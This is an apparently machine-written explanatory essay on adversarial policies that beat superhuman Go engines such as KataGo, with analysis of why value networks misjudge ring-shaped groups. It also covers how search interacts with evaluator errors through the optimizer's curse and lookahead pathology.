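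The stones come off the board under any version of the rules, so the adversary's wins don't depend on a scoring convention. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* includes ten games against the patched engine with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. It gives up most of the board to build its trap, so it has almost nothing left if the trap fails.

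In all ten games the expert examined that the adversary lost, it got KataGo to build a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring, or guaranteed its capture on the next turn, but it let KataGo escape. In some of these cases, the adversary's search had predicted that KataGo would not defend, so immediate capture seemed unnecessary. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement. It may have detected the danger, but most of its moves were also ordinary ways to finish a game it was winning comfortably.

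The expert sampled games from throughout the adversary's training and found no consistent strategy in the early ones, although the adversary was already beating the weakest victims. After about 220 million training steps, it was luring its victims into building one very large group with few liberties. It surrounded the group with single stones that the victim could capture at any time. The victim's fatal mistake was often to connect two of its groups, which filled one of their last two liberties. Rings became the main method at around 270 million steps, but the adversary did not consistently beat victims that used search until near the end of training, at 545 million.

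The attack has also worked against later versions of KataGo than the one Wang and colleagues tested. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), by Tseng, McLean and colleagues, reports that new cyclic adversaries beat versions whose training had included cyclic positions.

### A weak player that beats a strong one

A program that beats the best Go engine might simply be a better Go player, and Wang and colleagues said they would hesitate to call that an attack. They wanted to see a circle of results in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats a human, and the human beats the adversary.

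FAR AI's *Human games* includes four games that Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, played against the adversaries. He beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the pass adversary by more than 250 points each time. The team then put the cyclic adversary on a public Go server for a month. It played over 2,300 games and ended with a rank of about 17 kyu, which is a novice's rank.

In these games the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies, so its model of its human opponents was wrong. The team doubts that an accurate model would have helped much, because the adversaries also did badly against other versions of KataGo. A player who was good at Go in general would find weaker opponents easier to beat, but the pass adversary's win rate against an older, weaker network fell to about 22 per cent as it specialised in beating the newest one. The cyclic adversary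 also had trouble with the weakest checkpoint of all. According to the expert, this checkpoint plays many unnecessary defensive moves when it is far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happen to save the group under attack.

### Other engines and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues also tried the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other engines. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent). Both engines were playing at a level that even the best humans almost never beat. The adversary was again using KataGo to predict its opponents' replies, so its predictions were often wrong.

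Low win rates like these could mean that the other engines judge rings better or that the adversary is bad at getting them to build rings. In *even superhuman go ais have surprising failure modes*, a discussion on LessWrong, an experienced Go player favours the second explanation, saying that all the engines have much the same weakness but the adversary has memorised particular move sequences for setting up the ring against KataGo.

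A human attacker's games support this explanation. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the strategy without a computer's help. He placed a small group for the engine to surround, encircled the ring that formed around it, and cut off the ring's escape before the engine reacted. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

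On the same public server, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available there, a customised version of KataGo. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move, and he won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

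The adversary isn't a very strong player and a human can copy its attack, though a Go player outside the team admits in *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* to having assumed otherwise on both points. Pelrine used the attack without being able to run the victim's network during a game or simulate its replies, so it doesn't depend on exact sequences of moves calculated for one network. It exploits a weakness that the engines share and that a person can understand.

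### Two related attacks

A DeepMind team had already trained opponents in a similar way to measure how exploitable a player is. The exploitability of a strategy π is

$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi))$$

where *v*\* is the result that perfect play would guarantee, *b*(π) is the best possible response to π, and *v*(π, *b*(π)) is the result that π gets against that response. In a small game, a computer can find the best response by going through every position. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained a program to approximate it in larger games. The trained program may miss even better responses, so its results provide only a lower limit on δ.

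Timbers and colleagues also point out that a single exploitability score can mislead, because a strong chess program with one losing line gets the same score as a program that always resigns. They suggest looking at how much training it takes to find the exploit as well. Their adversary could beat a chess version of AlphaZero from an early stage of training but not a later one, probably because the adversary never won a game against the later version to learn from.

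In Go, their adversary beat a version of AlphaZero that they had trained themselves. The two players passed only when the board was almost full, and AlphaZero evaluated its position as winning until the end. As in the pass attack, the result depended on dead stones left on the board, and AlphaZero would have won under human scoring.

Timbers and colleagues looked into why AlphaZero passed. Its policy head gave passing such a low probability that the search hardly explored it until the game was nearly over. When it did, the value head scored the pass at 1.0, a certain win, although passing lost the game. In one case, further search lowered the score to 0.23, but by then the pass had so many visits that AlphaZero played it anyway. A single game can therefore contain both an outside attack and error selection. Here, an outside opponent led AlphaZero to this board, and AlphaZero's own search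 then chose a losing move because its score was too high.

Wang and colleagues report that, in a 2022 version of this work, the adversary won 90 per cent of its games against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent against AlphaZero with 800 visits. They estimate that the strength of AlphaZero with 800 visits was between that of a top-300 player and slightly better than any human. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that the two attacks were strong evidence against AlphaZero's whole method, because two teams had found distinct exploits in distinct programs. A reader asked how anyone knew that the exploits were distinct. The exploit from 2020 has much in common with the pass attack, so it adds little evidence that engines of this kind misjudge groups in the way the cyclic attack requires.

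Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, altered board positions instead of playing against the engines. They added one or two "meaningless" stones that could not affect the outcome, then checked whether the engine now preferred a bad move. They succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against networks without search and more than 58 per cent of the time against engines with 50 simulations per move.

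Wang and colleagues criticise this test as unrealistic. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves as input, and in the altered positions this history implies that KataGo had just chosen to play one of the pointless stones. An attacker who could make an engine play a particular move would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. The results show that misjudged positions are close to ordinary ones, but not that either player would ever aim for them.

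Wang and colleagues also describe a board position that a member of the team built by hand. Black has several separate columns of stones and can win by connecting them and then capturing a large white group. Whenever White plays between two columns, Black only has to connect those two. Humans find this easy, but Black has to get it right every time. When KataGo plays both sides from this position, Black loses 40 per cent of the games. These games involve no adversary, but a person chose the starting position, and it looks quite unlike anything in a real game.

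## What the losing engine believed, and what more search changed

Wang and colleagues compared the two players' estimates of who would win, turn by turn, in games that KataGo lost to the cyclic adversary. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game. It then collapsed, often just one move before the ring was captured. In some games it swung up and down first. In one of these, the swings lasted from move 248 to move 272, during a fight in which the players kept retaking a single stone. The adversary's estimate changed more slowly and was less confident.

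The pass attack produced even larger errors. In every game of the 250-game sample, KataGo's value head estimated KataGo's chance of winning at more than 99.5 per cent after its last move, although it won only 1.2 per cent of the games. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's much smaller network estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6 per cent, which was almost exactly right, and its score predictions were typically off by about two points. Wang and colleagues conclude that neural networks can evaluate these positions accurately, and suspect that KataGo's network failed because such games are so unlike the ones it trained on.

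### Scoring the predictions

To measure KataGo's errors over a whole game, Wang and colleagues used a standard penalty called binary cross-entropy. If KataGo gives a probability *q* to the player who goes on to win, the penalty is

$$-\ln q$$

An estimate that KataGo has a 50 per cent chance of winning gives a log loss of 0.69 whoever wins. An estimate of 99 per cent gives a log loss of 0.01 if KataGo wins and 4.6 if it loses.

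KataGo used 4,096 visits per move in this test. In the games it lost, its average penalty stayed well above the ordinary self-play level for most of the game and fell to about that level only 40 to 50 moves before the end. The late drop makes sense because play often continues long after the ring is captured. In the games KataGo won, the same confidence incurred very little penalty.

KataGo lost 97.3 per cent of its games at this setting, so an accurate estimate would have given it about a 3 per cent chance of winning. Sorting the games by winner therefore can't explain much of its overconfidence, although it makes any player look overconfident in the games it lost, even one whose estimates are accurate on average.

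A more serious limit of the self-play comparison is that it can't expose an error both copies of KataGo share. A low penalty in self-play shows only that KataGo is good at predicting who wins when it plays itself. The penalty stays low even if both copies wrongly treat a ring as safe.

The result of a game can also differ from the true value of its positions. In the game that the team's expert analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time before move 189. An estimate of 99 per cent at move 150 was therefore about right for a player who would go on to defend the ring, and wrong only as a prediction of what KataGo would do. After move 189 the position was lost, and a high estimate was wrong by either standard. Much of the penalty in the lost games thus comes from positions that KataGo should have won, so the penalty alone overstates how many positions KataGo overrated.

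### Why rings confuse the network

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network counts a ring's liberties more than once. Most of the network's layers are convolutional, so they combine information only from neighbouring points on the board. Such a network can count a long group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone, one layer at a time. This works if the group has ends, because the count stops there. On a ring, the count returns to where it started, with nothing to mark those liberties as already counted.

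Suppose a ring has six liberties and the stones attacking it have eight. Each side is trying to fill the other's liberties first, so the ring should lose. If the network counts around the ring twice, it gets twelve liberties instead of six, and the ring appears to be winning easily.

Counting correctly would take a more complicated method, and self-play does little to train the network to use one. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt come up naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. He has said he is more than 70 per cent confident in the general idea.

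The Go player who wrote *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* doubted that this was the whole story, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group's liberties are on the inside. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring, so KataGo's success with them suggests that the ring causes the error. He had also edited many of the misjudged positions to break the ring without changing the rest of the fight, and the error went away.

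In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said nobody was entirely sure why networks make this mistake. He gave another example of a rule that works for ordinary groups but fails for rings. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real from the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more, the eye is normally false, meaning the opponent can eventually destroy it. But a ring can live with two eyes that look false by this test.

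A network that relied on the eye rule would treat some living rings as dead, the opposite of the error in the cyclic attack. A network may therefore score some rings too low and others too high. The adversary uses only the rings that KataGo overrates.

Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the error inside the network. They made pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and one without. To break a ring, they changed the colour of one stone or two adjacent stones, or moved a stone one point on the board. These changes didn't affect the best move or the safety of any group, and they changed the score by at most one point. They then ran the network on both positions without search and compared its activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes.

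The clearest difference was at layer 26, in two or three of its 256 channels. Each channel holds one number per board point, and in these channels the numbers differed across the whole board. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The pattern appeared in a position built by hand and in one from a real game, and more faintly in a position where the ring was safe. It was absent in a control pair where the ring was already broken and the altered stone made no difference.

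The same channels also stood out when Wang and colleagues gave one ring position to two versions of KataGo, only one of which had trained on such positions. This strengthens the case that the channels are involved in judging rings. But the two versions already differed noticeably from around layer 21, so the error may begin earlier and simply be most visible at layer 26. The activations also don't show that the network is counting liberties twice, because they fit any explanation in which it processes rings differently from other groups, including Wu's.

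### How often KataGo lost when it searched more

A search that looked far enough ahead would find the capture, whatever causes the error. Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic adversary against KataGo at several search settings, sometimes with the patch that stops KataGo from passing too early. The table's last column gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for each win rate.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
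|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| No search | Unpatched | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% | 94.3–96.9% |
| 4,096 | Unpatched | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1–98.2% |
| 1 million | Unpatched | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million | Unpatched | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

The last two results come from only 50 games each, and their intervals overlap so much that the difference between them could be chance. (Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues give 76.7 per cent for ten million visits, which is well within the interval.) The drop in the adversary's win rate between 4,096 and a million visits is much harder to explain by chance. At the 4,096-visit rate, the adversary would have lost one or two games in 50, but it lost nine.

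More search seems to have changed how often KataGo lost, but not how badly. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* includes eight of the games at ten million visits. The adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. At this setting KataGo takes more than an hour per move on expensive home hardware, and Wang and colleagues conclude that search is not a practical defence.

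The table may understate how much search helps. To finish the longest games in a reasonable time, the team ran the search in parallel, using 10 threads at a million visits and 1,024 at ten million. For a given number of visits, an engine usually plays worse with more threads.

But the table may also overstate how much search protects KataGo, because the adversary predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search, and this becomes less accurate the more KataGo searches. Against KataGo with eight visits, the pass adversary won only 15 per cent of its games using this prediction, but 88 per cent when it simulated KataGo's full search. Against KataGo with 16 visits, it won only 8 per cent even with the full simulation. An older version of the cyclic adversary did worse as KataGo searched more, but it won all its games when it simulated the full search in tests.

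A poorly informed attacker therefore accounts for some of the decline. Wang and colleagues add that an adversary may do worse against an opponent that searches more than any it trained against. They also suggest that KataGo might build fewer rings when it searches more, without judging them any better, just as a person who hates mushrooms will rarely eat a poisonous one even if they are bad at recognising which are poisonous. That explanation, if correct, would count against the claim that search leads an engine toward positions it misjudges.

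### The last chance to save the game

To avoid these problems, Wang and colleagues gave KataGo more search in fixed positions, so the results did not depend on the adversary's predictions or on whether KataGo would build a ring. The expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. He chose positions with a fairly clear difference between winning and losing moves. The team then noted which move KataGo ranked first when given more visits.

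They did the same with six positions in which the ring could be captured just three moves after the mistake, to see whether traps this short could fool a larger search.

| Visits | Winning move ranked first (10 positions) | Winning move ranked first (6 short traps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

In the one short trap that was still unsolved, KataGo chose wrongly with a million visits and correctly with 2.5 million. These results are the best evidence that search improves KataGo's judgement of rings, because they compare the same positions with different amounts of search.

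However, the team chose only positions in which KataGo had gone wrong at 1,600 visits, so its score could only improve. The test can show that more search corrects errors, but not how often it replaces a good move with a bad one. Measuring that would require including positions that KataGo got right at 1,600 visits. Even in this sample, KataGo ranked a winning move first in one position at 50,000 visits, preferred a move that settled nothing at 100,000, and returned to a winning move at 250,000.

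Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. Even with a billion visits for each position, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

A thousand times as much search can fail because KataGo's value head often detects the danger too late. Its estimate often collapses only a move before the capture, so a search that stops earlier only averages high scores. Searching deeper quickly increases the number of lines to cover. With four plausible moves at each turn, looking six moves ahead means covering 4<sup>6</sup>, or 4,096, lines of play, and looking eight moves ahead means covering 65,536.

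The adversary seems to have learned to make its traps longer. Wang and colleagues counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to escape and the capture, in 25 games at each of two settings. The average was 6.4 moves when KataGo used 1,600 visits, and 8.4 when it used ten million against a later adversary that had trained against much more search, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.014). In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu, posting as lightvector, noticed something similar in a KataGo network since trained on ring positions, which had improved mostly in positions not many moves from the capture.

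Search deals with short blind spots much more easily. FAR AI describes a "gift attack" on a later version of KataGo, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't take one back because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attack takes only two or three moves. It won 91 per cent of games against KataGo with 512 visits, but it does not work at high visits.

### What the decline implies about search

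With more visits, KataGo became harder to beat, and it found the winning move more often in the positions the expert had selected. If the main effect of its search were to find positions that its value head overrates, more visits would have given it more opportunities to do so and should have made it easier to beat. The benefit of search was even clearer against an adversary from an earlier stage of training, which consistently beat KataGo without search but won almost no games once KataGo had 4,096 visits.

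This is good evidence that search helps KataGo more than it hurts against the cyclic attack, but it doesn't rule out some harm. A small search might make KataGo more likely to fall for the attack, even if a larger one corrects the error. The win rates could not show this because KataGo already loses every game without search.

The win rate also depends on both how often KataGo builds a vulnerable ring and how often it then fails to save it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engine using a shallow search builds a ring in 60 per cent of games and loses it in 95 per cent of those, so it loses 57 per cent of its games this way. If a deeper search builds a ring in 80 per cent of games but loses it in only 60 per cent of those, the total falls to 48 per cent. The deeper search makes the engine harder to beat even though it enters the misjudged positions more often.

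KataGo chooses where to put every stone in the ring, although the adversary arranges the surroundings. If KataGo joins the stones because its value head overrates the result, that could be error selection. But joining them can also be the right move. In one of Pelrine's wins against KataGo with 100,000 visits, he created a position in which KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in the ring. KataGo's mistake came later, when it failed to defend the completed ring.

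When KataGo fails to defend, it seems to be choosing among moves it rates about equally rather than favouring the losing ones. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes engines playing elsewhere while the attacker closes in on the ring, often with the slightly slack moves they make when far ahead. KataGo rates nearly every move in these games as winning, so a mistaken score can hardly stand out. If thirty moves all score about 99 per cent and only three of them save the ring, KataGo will probably choose one of the other 27, even if its search has no tendency to favour them.

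## How search picks out its own evaluator's errors

Error selection is the tendency of the highest-scored option to have too high a score, and it occurs even without an opponent. How much it harms a Go engine depends mostly on how many moves the engine compares and whether its scoring errors are small and common or large and rare.

### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in 2006 as the optimizer's curse. Suppose a chooser has *n* options with true values *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>n</sub>, but sees only an estimate of each, written with a hat. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that each one equals the true value on average. The chooser takes option *i*\*, which has the highest estimate. Call the option that is really the best *i*′. Then

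$$\hat v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i'} - v_{i'}$$

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than *i*′, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than *i*\*. The last quantity is the estimation error for one fixed option, so it averages zero. The first quantity, the chooser's overestimate of its own choice, therefore averages zero or more. This proof, from Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), makes no assumption about what the chooser wants.

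The size of the overestimate is easiest to work out when all the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The average overestimate is then σ times

$$m_n = \int x \, n\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a draw falls below *x*. The factor *n* is there because any of the options could come out on top, and Φ(*x*)<sup>n−1</sup> is the probability that all the others score lower. The integral comes to 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

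Suppose a Go engine has 20 moves to choose from, each with a true winning chance of 0.50, and its evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. The best-looking move will score about 0.50 + 1.87 × 0.05, or 0.59, on average. That score implies 59 wins in 100 games, but the engine will win only 50 on average. Choosing that move doesn't lower its chance of winning, because the other 19 moves were no better.

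The errors only cost games when the moves differ in quality. For this case Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose true values lie an equal distance apart. If the moves' real chances are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 and the errors are as before, the engine picks the best move 73 per cent of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.027 on average. With gaps three times as wide, it picks the best move 98 per cent of the time and the overestimate almost disappears. (The original article had put the overestimate in the first case at less than half the correct figure.)

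Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with some scepticism and move it towards what is normal for options of that kind. If true values have mean *m* and standard deviation τ, and everything is normally distributed, the adjusted estimate is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat v - m)$$

When every estimate is equally reliable, this adjustment lowers the top score without changing which option is on top. It changes the choice when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose moves normally have winning chances of around 0.50, give or take 0.05. A familiar move scores 0.60 with a typical error of 0.02, and a strange one scores 0.70 with a typical error of 0.20. After adjustment, the familiar move scores 0.59 and the strange one scores 0.51.

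Ben-Haim asks where the chooser would get these distributions. A value head that returns a single number gives no measure of how unreliable that number is. Training partly makes up for this, because the penalty for squared errors pushes each score towards the average result of similar positions. This helps least with positions that are rare in training, where the head may wrongly give a score close to a certain win or loss.

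### Rare errors and large searches

Small errors of the usual bell-shaped kind don't get much worse as a search grows. A few large ones can. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 is a lost position that the value head scores at 0.99, high enough to beat any honest score. The probability that *n* independent candidates include at least one of these is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n$$

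| Candidates compared | Average top score from ordinary errors alone (true value 0.50) | Chance of including a badly overrated candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 0.72 | over 99.9% |

Increasing the number of candidates from 20 to 100,000 adds only 0.13 to the inflation from ordinary errors. But the engine goes from almost never encountering the rare error to almost always encountering it, and whenever it does, it chooses a lost position. An evaluator that is excellent on average can therefore be unreliable for a very large search. The answerer in the LessWrong debate makes this point about generators and batch sizes.

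Go networks make errors of this size even in positions that no adversary has set up. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) includes a textbook problem in which Black can save a group by letting White capture some stones and then capturing in return. On a scale from −1 to +1, the network scored one position in the problem at 0.99 for White and the next at −0.61 for Black. The study suggests that this pattern, which players call *ishinoshita*, may be too rare in the training data. The position comes from a book of hard problems, though, so it doesn't show how often a search would run into such errors.

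The table also assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, but in Go they often are not. Smith and Winkler show why independence matters with two equally good options, each equally likely to be overrated or underrated. If the errors are independent, at least one option is overrated 75 per cent of the time. If the errors always match, both options are overrated half the time and underrated the other half, and the chosen option's estimate is right on average.

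If a misjudged ring stays on the board whatever the engine plays, the error raises the scores of all the engine's moves together and gives it no reason to prefer one. This is roughly what happens late in a cyclic attack, when KataGo rates nearly every move as winning. For the same reason, a thousand positions that all contain the same ring are closer to one candidate than to a thousand, so an engine with 100,000 visits gets far fewer independent chances to find a rare error than the bottom row of the table suggests.

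### What weakens the effect in a Go engine

Averaging the scores below each move removes much of the error. If a move's average covers *k* positions whose errors each have standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

With uncorrelated errors and 100 positions below each move, an error of 0.05 shrinks to 0.005, and the best-looking of the 20 equal moves scores about 0.51 instead of 0.59. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the error never falls below 0.025 however long the engine searches, and the best-looking move still scores about 0.55. When the evaluator misjudges a particular shape, its errors are correlated in this way, because most of the positions below a move will contain that shape.

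The policy head reduces the number of candidates. If a position has 200 legal moves and the search concentrates on five of them, ordinary errors inflate the best score by 1.16 standard deviations instead of 2.75. The search is also less likely to meet a rare large error, unless the policy head favours the misjudged moves, which it might well do because it was trained on searches that used the same value head. The protection can also fail when the search eventually reaches a misjudged move, as it did when AlphaZero finally explored the losing pass in Timbers and colleagues' games.

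When a line reaches the end of the game, the search uses the real result, so there is no evaluator error to select. On a full-size board this helps only late in the game, and even then only partly. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2024) compared KataGo with an exact solver on specially structured endgame puzzles. In *Analyzing KataGo*, the thesis version of this work, KataGo succeeded in 90.8 per cent of its matches against the solver.

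### The imagined opponent

Go has a further protection that most planning problems lack. KataGo's search uses the same evaluator to choose the opponent's moves, so the simulated opponent avoids positions that KataGo overrates for itself. A real adversary enters them willingly. This is a deduction from how the search works, not a published result.

In the following tree, each side moves once. The values are invented, on the scale from −1 to +1, and all are from the engine's point of view.

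| Engine's move | Opponent's reply | Engine's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | any | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| B | X | +0.9 | −1 |
| B | Y | +0.3 | +0.3 |

The evaluator's only mistake is to overrate the position after X. An engine without this error would find that B loses to X and play A. The flawed engine's search assumes the opponent will answer B with Y, because Y scores lower for the engine (+0.3) than X does (+0.9). It therefore values B at +0.3 and plays it.

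When the engine plays a copy of itself, the copy replies Y and the engine gets the +0.3 it expected, so the game never reveals that X would have won for the copy. An adversary that has learned to exploit the error answers the same move with X. The engine's estimate then jumps to +0.9 just as its position becomes lost. KataGo's confident losses to the cyclic adversary follow this pattern.

Now suppose the planner has the same evaluator and the same positions to choose from as the Go engine, but no opponent, so it makes both moves itself. It compares +0.2, +0.3 and +0.9, chooses B followed by X for the mistaken +0.9, and ends up at −1.

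The opponent also holds back ordinary errors. Suppose the engine has 20 moves with 20 replies to each, and all 400 resulting positions have a true value of 0.50 and independent errors of 0.05. A planner that could choose both moves would find a best score of about 0.65. An engine that assumes the worst reply to each of its moves, and then takes the best move, arrives at about 0.45. The opponent's choice selects errors in the other direction and slightly more than cancels the engine's own. If the opponent moves first and the engine second, the figure is 0.55, still much closer to the truth than 0.65. (A Go engine averages instead of taking exact maximums and minimums, so the real effects would be milder.)

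This protection fails when every reply leads to a position that the engine overrates. If each reply independently had a 10 per cent chance of doing so, two replies would both do so 1 per cent of the time, and twenty would almost never all do so. But a ring that is already on the board stays there after most replies, so the imagined opponent can't avoid the error by choosing among them. The opponent mainly makes such positions less likely to arise. To set up the cyclic attack, somebody has to play many moves on stones inside the ring that the network considers dead, and an opponent who shares the network's opinion has no reason to play them.

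An outside opponent may therefore be necessary to reveal an error even if the engine's search strongly favors its own evaluator's errors. Large rings whose safety is in doubt are rare in self-play. This could be because KataGo's search doesn't tend to seek them out, or because it does but the other player never cooperates. Their rarity in self-play is therefore weak evidence about planners that have no opponent.

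Simulating the opponent protects the engine in a second way, because the search looks for strong replies to the engine's moves. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) is the closest thing to an experiment on this, and it uses the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. After a fixed number of visits, Joshi's version of the search stops shifting visits towards the opponent's stronger replies and samples the replies in the proportions they had reached, while the engine's own moves still get the full search.

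In one self-play game, with 1,000 visits per move and the opponent's replies fixed after five, White had a roughly equal position. Ordinary search picks a rook move that keeps it equal. The modified search pushed a pawn instead, because the network scored the resulting position at 0.004 for White, almost exactly even. Joshi puts its real value at −0.82, close to a certain loss. The network's score moved toward that value only after Black's reply, when it fell to about −0.34.

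Joshi says the modified search makes a "self-adversarial attack" on the engine's own errors, and considers this useful because the games would expose the network to positions it misjudges. Ordinary search led mostly to draws. When the search fixed the opponent's replies after a single visit, decisive games outnumbered draws by more than 2.5 to 1.

This is good evidence that the imagined opponent keeps an engine out of positions it misjudges. But it comes from one independent researcher's preprint, and the pawn case is a single chosen example. It also bears more directly on the imagined opponent's search for refutations than on its reluctance to enter overrated positions. Someone could make the same change to KataGo's search and count how often it builds rings against ordinary opponents. If rings became much more common, the imagined opponent would be a large part of the reason KataGo seldom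 builds them now.

### When looking further ahead makes choices worse

Searching further can lead a program to choose worse moves, even with no adversary trained against it. Nau (1980) proved this in *Pathology on Game Trees*. In the simplest of Nau's trees, each position offers two moves. A winning player has one move that keeps the win and one that loses it, while both of a losing player's moves lose. The evaluator makes random errors, and its errors on different positions are independent.

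A simple example is an evaluator that labels each position as won or lost and is right 90 per cent of the time. The program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, evaluates the resulting positions, and works back, assuming each side picks its best option. It breaks ties between its own moves at random.

| Moves looked ahead | Chance of choosing the winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 83% |
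| 4 | 77% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 7 | 64% |

The search selects evaluation errors for both players. When all the program's moves lose, overrating just one of the resulting positions is enough to make the current position look won. The program mistakes such a position for a win 10 per cent of the time when it evaluates the position directly, 19 per cent when it looks one move ahead, and 47 per cent when it looks five moves ahead. The imagined opponent's moves favour underrated positions in the same way, which makes won positions look lost. Won and lost positions come to have similar scores, and the program increasingly has to choose between ties.

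Nau showed that, for almost any such evaluator and all but finitely many trees of this type, the choice becomes no better than random as the search gets deeper, unless the search reaches the end of the game. It doesn't become worse than random, which could happen if the search sought only positions overrated for the program. But Nau already noted in 1980 that chess and checkers programs didn't seem to have this problem, and he suspected that other features of those games overrode it.

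Later work identified some of these features. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) tried to determine which factors matter most. According to the summary of that work in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022), the problem is worst when each position has many moves, the evaluator has few distinct scores, and neighbouring positions have unrelated true values. It was not widespread in real games, although parts of chess and some versions of the game kalah showed it. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) found that modelling the evaluator's errors more suitably, with real-number scores, was enough to remove the problem. In Go, a position and its successor differ by one stone and usually have the same winner, which makes the game quite unlike Nau's trees.

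The pathology can also occur without an opponent. *Thinking Too Much* studies it in programs that find routes across the maps of commercial computer games, and describes it as far less well understood there than in two-player games.

Nau's program used minimax, while Go engines use Monte Carlo tree search. Nguyen and Ramanujan looked for the same problem in the most common form of that search. They generated artificial games with a setting called the critical rate, the probability that a move other than the designated best one gives up a win.

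They ran searches of 10 to 100,000 visits on 500 games for each combination of settings, and measured how often the search chose a winning move. At a critical rate of 1, larger searches eventually chose winning moves less often than small ones in every combination. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves per position and the search explored widely, and at 0.5 it hardly happened.

Nguyen and Ramanujan also prove that this can happen with a perfect evaluator, so it isn't direct evidence that tree search finds its evaluator's errors. In their theorem, the search explores so evenly that it visits good and bad replies alike. Far down the tree, the proportion of won positions is nearly the same below a winning move as below a losing one. Averaging therefore gives the two moves almost equal values, and the search can't tell them apart even though the evaluator has no errors to select.

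The theorem requires a very large exploration constant, about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 positions, although the problem also appeared in experiments with much smaller constants. The critical rate is closer to real play. Nguyen and Ramanujan used the engine Stockfish to examine chess positions and found a rate above 0.9 in about 40 to 50 per cent of them.

Joshi reports that more search eventually lowered the win rate of a working chess engine, Leela, in queen odds chess. In this form of the game, one side starts without its queen and relies on a weaker opponent making mistakes. Playing without a queen against a fixed opponent, Leela won 23 per cent of its games with 100 positions searched per move, 35 per cent with 800, and only 25 per cent with 20,000. With the modified search, it won 37, 58 and 82 per cent respectively.

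Joshi attributes this decline to deep search assuming nearly perfect replies, which a weak opponent won't play. The better the engine gets at finding a strong player's refutations of its traps, the fewer traps it sets. This decline, too, has a cause other than overrated positions, so a fall in results with more search would not by itself show that KataGo was exploiting its evaluator.

In ordinary play, recent measurements still show that search helps. *PureTD* (2026) introduces a backgammon program that plays well without search and tests it with look-ahead. The program's error rating, where lower is better, fell from 0.80 without look-ahead to 0.40 with one step and 0.29 with two. These ratings come from another backgammon program's analysis, so they could miss errors that both programs make. Even so, if looking ahead mainly picked out its evaluator's errors, the rating should have risen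 rather than fallen by almost two thirds.

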